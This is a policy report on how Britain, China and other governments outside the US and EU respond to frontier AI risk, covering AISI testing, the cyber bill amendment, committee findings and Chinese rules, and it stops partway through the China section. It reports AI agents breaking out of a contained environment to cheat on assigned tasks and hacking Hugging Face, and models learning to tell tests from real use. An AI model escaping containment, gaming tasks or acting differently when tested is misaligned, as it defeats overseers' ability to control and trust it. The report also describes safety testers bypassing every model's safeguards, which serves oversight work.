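# How governments outside the United States and European Union have responded to frontier AI risk

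## What warnings about frontier AI have governments had to answer?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them, which plan and carry out long tasks using tools, with little supervision. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and official bodies have warned that these systems could help people cause mass harm, or that humans could lose control of them. Nearly all the companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, and the best-known arguments about regulating the technology have taken place in Washington and Brussels. Other governments have had to answer the same warnings, though most have no frontier developer in their own country. Britain and China have said and done the most. South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, India, Singapore, Brazil, the Gulf states and African governments have also responded,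 some with laws and many with unenforceable guidance.

### The terms and the feared harms

Frontier models are a type of general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers train a model with a program that processes huge quantities of data and responds to mistakes by adjusting the strength of the connections in a network of simple units. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

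Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Publication helps researchers and users with little money, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a published model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it without monitoring. If a government learns of a dangerous flaw after release, it can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but it can't do the same for copies already on thousands of private computers.

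Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The difference matters when people argue about incidents, because an agent that escapes its developer's control for a few days before the developer stops it meets only the first definition, and only for those days.

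Recurring warnings about frontier AI include deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, and loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. As an example of misuse, Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could aid in building biological weapons. Control was lost in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

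Either cause could disrupt critical systems, the services that a whole society depends on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This example is a forecast, while the other two describe things that people and agents have already tried. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks a little differently, and their third group, "systemic" risk, covers slower effects such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement.

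### What each warning asked for

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US organisation, published a one-sentence warning that the world should take the danger of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as it takes pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

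The signatories asked governments to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but they didn't propose any particular measure. Their reason, given in the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might "open up discussion". This made the statement easy to sign, and just as easy for a minister to welcome without acting on it. An open letter from the same year had proposed a pause in training giant models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers they wanted to study.

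The *International AI Safety Reports* originated at the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the work. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominating countries include China, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States.

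Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policy. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. Some of their evidence is firm. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues were less alarmed about loss of control. They wrote that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, though models had become better at telling a test from real use. Their evidence stops in December 2025. The Hugging Face hack did little economic damage, so it does not contradict their assessment under their strict definition, but it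 makes that assessment a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Companies had meanwhile been asking governments to do more. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing the slowness of legislatures to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. A Toda Peace Institute commentary noted that he now considered transparency insufficient and thought governments should be able to constrain the deployment of dangerous systems.

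*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September 2026, three days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning about the technology. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the Hugging Face hack. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors; he believes this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He does not propose to halt training. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work, and outside checks on it, to keep up. The plan has three steps, each with a request to governments:

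- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself at once. Governments should require the other frontier companies to match it.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements, so they need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes the request to Washington as a narrow antitrust waiver: governments need not join the talks, only permit them.
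- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as each side can verify what the other does.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He likens it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side with its deterrent.

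In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. He again rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

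*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. They did not all endorse the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities" and wanted other countries and academia involved.

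Some industry leaders also openly opposed a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said each company already has the incentive and the legal liability to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who saw no need for new laws. Their opposition matters more than their number suggests. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht argues that if a single major developer carries on at full speed, almost as much risk remains as before.

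### Doubts about the warnings

Many critics first question the AI companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is about to go public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, with US elections and share listings approaching (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

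Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years, and its position at the time of the Paris summit supports that claim. OpenAI cited a recent pause in training its most advanced models. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing, and that the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption before acting. The latter statement would be surprising if OpenAI's aim were to obtain the exemption.

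None of this settles whether the companies are sincere, and probably nothing could. Martin describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace only with some assurance that its rivals would slow down too. A sincere company in that position would ask for coordinated rules, but so would a cynical market leader that wanted to preserve its lead. Karpf's argument does not depend on sincerity, since he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and still asks why the industry should police itself. Taken that way, the objection supports public authority over the pace of development and gives governments no reason to ignore the danger.

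Evidence about how likely the worst outcomes are is thin. Coxon warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science echoed the claim. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about the risks of future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The scenarios they present for 2030 range from stagnation to sharp acceleration. Even for biological weapons, a more concrete worry, they find it hard to judge how far material obstacles still stop people who have the knowledge.

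Amodei answers that disaster has no fixed probability, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. That seems right, but it does not help a finance ministry decide how much to spend on the problem. In September, President Trump went much further than the doubters and dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". But by November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

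Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. The companies' replies do not really address this criticism. A similar criticism could be made of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on frontier risks.

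Some people who accept the danger have doubts about the proposed remedy. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. In his exchange with Leicht, Scott Singer says such tools are essential for checking that companies keep their word, but that the science behind them is at an early stage.

### Why a country's position matters

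Amodei's requests apply to some governments more than others. Only a government with a frontier company in its jurisdiction can order that company to admit evaluators. China has such companies and can give orders to their managers, and it is also the main party on the other side of any global agreement. Britain is in between, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, a US company. British law applies to DeepMind's staff and premises there, but Alphabet has the final say over what DeepMind trains and releases.

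Most other countries use models built abroad. Some can build their own, and South Korea's LG and Canada's Cohere both have general-purpose models. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers need a new one every few months to keep up. A government that relies on foreign models can set conditions for selling them in its market, but if the market is small, a developer may stay away and leave the country's firms and hospitals without its model. Threatening to keep a foreign open-weight model off the market has little effect.

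All governments have roughly the same tools, though their strength varies by place. Governments can test models, usually through an AI safety institute, a public body that studies advanced systems but generally can't regulate them. Testing before release depends on the developer providing the model, and it becomes less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. Governments can also issue guidance and voluntary codes, which are inexpensive but not binding. Legislation can compel disclosure, testing or a halt to deployment, but only if the company has something within the courts' jurisdiction. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were making parts of it law.

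A state can also buy access to a foreign model or computing power. It may write safety terms into the contract, though a buyer that badly needs the product has little leverage to insist on them. The remaining option is to negotiate with the companies or the governments that host them. For countries without a frontier developer, this may be the only way to influence how fast frontier AI advances, and they have reason to ask on what terms they would join. The Toda Peace Institute, writing about Amodei's June proposals, doubted that the rest of the world would cooperate with a system that advanced economies had designed and then presented to it.

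## Why does Britain test frontier models but have no law for them?

Britain has one of the world's most respected public bodies for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law requires companies to show it anything. American developers let AISI examine their models voluntarily, and ministers fear that a law would make them less willing. Critics, many of them in the governing Labour Party, think a safety check is worth little if the company can refuse it.

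### Voluntary from the start

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that ruled out a new AI law for the time being. It left existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to deal with AI in their own fields. None was responsible for general-purpose models themselves. That spring Sunak also set up a taskforce of researchers to study these models, with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit.

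Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments could test their next models before release, but the agreement had no legal force. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer words, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Ministers postponed the bill more than once during 2025. Newspapers reported that they did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration, which disliked such rules, and later that they were planning a broader bill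 that would also deal with copyright. No such bill had appeared when Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. This was narrower than the government's earlier idea of AI safety, which covered preventing both accidental and deliberate harm from AI, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Loss of control stayed in the institute's programme even though it can happen without the attacker that the word "security" suggests, and by late 2026 AISI was warning the prime minister about it.

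### What AISI can do, and what it cannot compel

AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). They test models for abilities a malicious user would want, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, and for behaviour that could lead to people losing control of them. Developers give them access to models, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. Some researchers set a model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and compare its results with those of earlier models and human experts. Others try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

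AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. AISI's researchers bypassed the safeguards of every system they attacked, but they reported that this was getting harder. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took about forty times as much effort to break.

Companies that let AISI test their models get a free search for flaws by staff who can draw on government knowledge of weapons that private testers don't have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed memoranda of understanding with the British government, but these are statements of intent that a company can drop without breaking the law. Washington also has some influence over the arrangement. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, said that AISI was evaluating the latest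 generation of models after work with leading developers and the US government. AISI would probably see less if either the companies or Washington became unfriendly.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the limits of voluntary cooperation in its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Such cooperation, it wrote, does not guarantee that AISI sees a new model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI concludes that a model would help a novice make a pathogen and the developer thinks the risk is small, AISI can argue with the company, tell ministers and perhaps publish its findings. Nobody in Britain can order the company to delay the release.

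In August 2025 about 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary international pledge on transparency. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the safety tests. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. No statute backed the pledge, so there was no legal way to settle the dispute.

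The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 made the question more urgent. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Few people in Britain both understand frontier AI and have worked in government, and the companies recruit from this group. That is a reason not to leave the terms of oversight to private agreement, though it does not make these people's advice wrong.

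### The October measures

Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, the first for a minister for AI. For some weeks it was hard to tell what the government's AI policy was. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan also denied sending cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the previous week, and enclosed a newspaper article as the statement of the government's approach.

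Narayan gave a clearer statement in the speech of 12 October, which began with child labour. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan's lesson was that a law needs an institution with the expertise to act. The history also supports the view that such an institution needs legal powers, since the Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has far more expertise than those four inspectors had, but it has no comparable right and depends on developers to grant it access.

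Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures announced that day were more modest. The Cabinet Office said that:

- the government would extend two pilots in which its own staff had used frontier AI to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in public systems;
- it would explore changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, so that hospitals and utilities were better protected against AI, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight;
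- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for;
- officials would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses;
- Britain would support AI verification, a new field concerned with checking whether developers' claims about how they built and tested a system are true.

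Most of this protects the possible victims of an AI incident and requires little of developers. Narayan appealed to developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but each company still decided what counted as adequate control.

### The clause in the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government went further than the speech had suggested and tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill is mainly about attacks on essential services. It toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for cutting corners.

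Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains how a bill about power stations and hospitals could apply to AI developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. The government would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to test its own models, and could impose sanctions if the developer did not comply. The bill could also cover makers of open-weight models.

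Smith is a critic writing an opinion piece. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Both accounts may well be accurate, since officials can do little to investigate an incident at a company they have no right to inspect.

Smith also objects to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial amendments, which probably left Monday 26 October as the only real chance to examine it. This is a fair complaint about such a wide power, even if the power is needed. Voters had heard about a frontier AI bill for two years, and the closest thing to it was a late addition to a bill about something else.

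At the start of December the powers were still not in force. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass the Bill and table another amendment, committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The AI provisions will then need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry. The power looked broad in October but could be quite narrow by the end of that process.

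A British law would also be hard to enforce against some foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Britain, so they would have a reason to pay a British fine. A Chinese developer that releases its weights for free and has no British business could ignore one. The government would then probably have to put pressure on the British hospital or power company that uses the model.

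### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. *Guardrails for growth* followed five weeks later. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

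The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to a model.
3. Developers' safety claims do not have to pass an independent check.
4. Controls on training, on containment and on a company's own use of a model before release are insufficient.
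5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are insufficient.
9. The rules on liability, and on redress for people who suffer harm, are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Some of these gaps matter more since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment inside the company in 2026. Testing before release is based on the assumption that a model is harmless until customers can use it, and a law that dealt only with release would have applied too late in this case. The fourth gap covers such cases, but it is the hardest for Britain to close because most training and internal testing takes place abroad, with Google DeepMind's work in London the main exception.

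The first gap affects most of the others. If Parliament gave ministers a power to stop a model without saying what level of risk justified its use, a company could reasonably complain that it could not know how to comply, and ministers might be too nervous to use the power. The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of them, and that they could spread widely through the British economy because they are cheap and easy to adopt.

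The committee made recommendations on each gap. It thought no single kind of law would be enough and proposed five approaches that might have to work together. Targeted legislation would deal with known risks. A statutory duty to prevent harm would oblige developers to look for dangers that Parliament had not listed, much as an employer must keep a workplace safe even without a rule for each machine. A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies. Criminal law would punish people who use models to do harm, and an international convention would deal with what Britain can't do alone. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. It also wanted AISI's access and ability to attract talent to be protected and strengthened.

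The committee also made an economic case for regulation. Citing OECD estimates, it wrote that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. It also suggested that Britain might export AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying systems for others. But the figures estimate what AI might contribute, not how much regulation would add. Rules might increase adoption by reassuring buyers or slow it by delaying products, and the estimates don't show which effect is larger.

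Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a related conclusion in September on civil liberties grounds. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists a lack of transparency, uncertain legal liability and a fragmented set of regulators among the problems with existing protections. The committee draws its members from both Houses, and its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was by then also asking for something much more drastic.

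### The campaign for a ban

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the former first minister of Northern Ireland, Arlene Foster, all signed. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter.

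The signatories also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement and build a coalition of willing countries, which answers the objection that a ban in Britain alone would leave everyone else free to carry on. The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Parliament set 13 November for its second reading, but bills of this kind seldom become law unless the government gives them time, so the campaign's main effect has been publicity.

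*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, the minister, saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan argued at Labour's autumn conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

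Lawyers disputed this. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from committing a crime. Breese also describes the case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. This weakens Narayan's argument, because if British copyright law discourages developers from training in Britain, they can train elsewhere and offer the finished model to British customers. At most, Narayan had shown that nobody is likely to build a superintelligence in Britain, but the signatories were worried about one built anywhere.

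The ban would be hard to draft because lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. A capability test might identify it only after the dangerous work was finished, and a test based on training compute might catch ordinary models. Other campaigners avoid the problem by asking for development to stop earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in Anthropic, told the BBC in December that AI training should pause.

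Members of the House of Lords called for something narrower, emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The response Kelly describes supported the aim but added that British firms must also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. The two are linked because a British order could close a data centre in Britain or cut off British users, but the model would keep running in the United States, and the harm would fall on any British company that had built its business on it.

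### Warnings from the top

The heads of MI5 and MI6 have added to the pressure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recalls that on 13 October Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the domestic security service, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. In early December Blaise Metreweli, chief of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Ministers could agree with Metreweli without changing AISI's powers, because a norm does not have to be a law.

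The strongest official warning came from AISI, whose directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the Commons committee chairs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that, on the present course, AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work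 for more powerful systems.

AISI has less reason to exaggerate the danger than the companies do, because it has no shares to sell. Its staff have also tested the models themselves. AISI depends on the companies for access to the models, but that would be a reason to understate the danger.

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails that Burnham wanted countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad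 actors. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be embedded in the laboratories, as Amodei had proposed in September.

Byrne noted that some of this closely matches his committee's list. But the committee wanted it enforced through British statutes, while Burnham spoke of a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Two days before the hearing, Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind. When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, Burnham answered that some people in the industry had themselves said intervention was needed.

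### The King's principles and the companies

On 4 December King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for another set of principles. He had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises private conferences on world affairs, arranged confidential discussions afterwards. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the ten Dumfries House Principles that resulted. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

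The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presented the principles as a way to head off "existential risks". The text is milder. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions "prudence at the frontier" as one of several themes and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sees no need for new AI laws, had attended the September meeting. People with such different views were unlikely to agree on anything a court could enforce.

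Individual companies did make statements that a minister could later quote back to them. George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI's builders have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, was more practical, saying that engineers must apply the principles by being clear about who is accountable at every stage from a system's design to its retirement, and by being equipped to intervene when something goes wrong.

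Google DeepMind's position matters more in Britain than any other developer's. The company had a part in the King's principles, and Hassabis has given qualified support to Amodei's plan, so it favours oversight in general. But neither commits it to accepting a British power to inspect its laboratories or stop a release.

British firms disagree about regulation, partly because their interests differ. A firm that sells software built on American models wants the newest model on the day it is released. Smith raises this concern, arguing that regulatory friction already delays some releases in Britain. A firm that sells testing or certification would gain if the law required testing, and the committee hopes that Britain will have many such firms.

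### Reynolds and Byrne

Two days after the reception, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain should not pass a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. His reasons, as Constantin reports them, were mostly about Britain's weak position. He said that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, and that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the race was between the United States and China. He thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

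Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. On this view, Britain's existing testing is a reason not to make testing compulsory. The fear has some basis, because AISI's access depends on companies' goodwill, and a company may show a researcher things that it would hide from an official who could fine it. But the argument would apply at any level of danger, and it would become stronger as the models became more valuable. Accepting it also leaves AISI unable to insist on seeing a model when a company has something to hide.

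Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers part of Reynolds's argument. British law can't slow a race between American and Chinese laboratories, and Byrne's committee acknowledged that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But those developers would still have to meet a condition of sale if they wanted British customers. Reynolds worried that they might stay away instead, but offered little evidence that they would.

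IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) describes the objection as one to unilateral restrictions. If that is the real objection, it is hard to reconcile with the government's own amendment to the cyber bill, which on Smith's reading would let Britain, acting alone, inspect foreign developers and make them test their models. The government could defensibly reply that the amendment covers only models that essential services use, whereas Reynolds was speaking of every frontier model. But that reply would concede that Britain can impose some duties on foreign developers without losing their products.

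The fear of losing access is also a much stronger argument against some of the committee's proposals than others. It is strongest against compulsory testing before release and the power to halt a deployment, because those could delay a product or keep it out of the country. It is a very weak argument against better protection for whistleblowers, because Google DeepMind's staff in London already work under British employment law, and a stronger right to report a danger would not require any company to hand over a model.

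## What rules does China have against losing control of AI?

China can keep a generative AI service from the public until its provider passes a safety assessment, whereas Britain's testers can study a model only if its developer agrees. But the Chinese assessment deals mostly with the answers a chatbot gives. Chinese officials have described loss of control more vividly than most governments, for example as an AI that copies itself and tries to seize power from humans, but those descriptions are in documents that developers don't have to obey.

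### Many measures and no AI law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, leads on AI and shares the work with several other bodies, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Since 2022 it has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and voices, generative AI, and the labelling of AI-made content. In July 2026 China added measures on AI ethics and on chatbots that imitate human companions, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*. Regulating by product lets the CAC respond quickly to new kinds of product, but it can miss dangers that don't come from a product, such as a model that escapes from the company still training it.

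Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC. Its national standards are often only "recommended", though a company that wants the CAC's approval has good reason to follow them. Its guidance documents carry even less weight.

The national legislature has said little about AI. In October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, which covers AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the article as a list of things the government will do, such as supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, so it would give developers few rules to follow.

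### What a company must do before a public launch

The rule that matters most to developers is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. A company with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the measures apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China, and Article 17 demands an assessment and a filing from any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in most public chatbots. A company that only develops a model, or uses it internally, is exempt.
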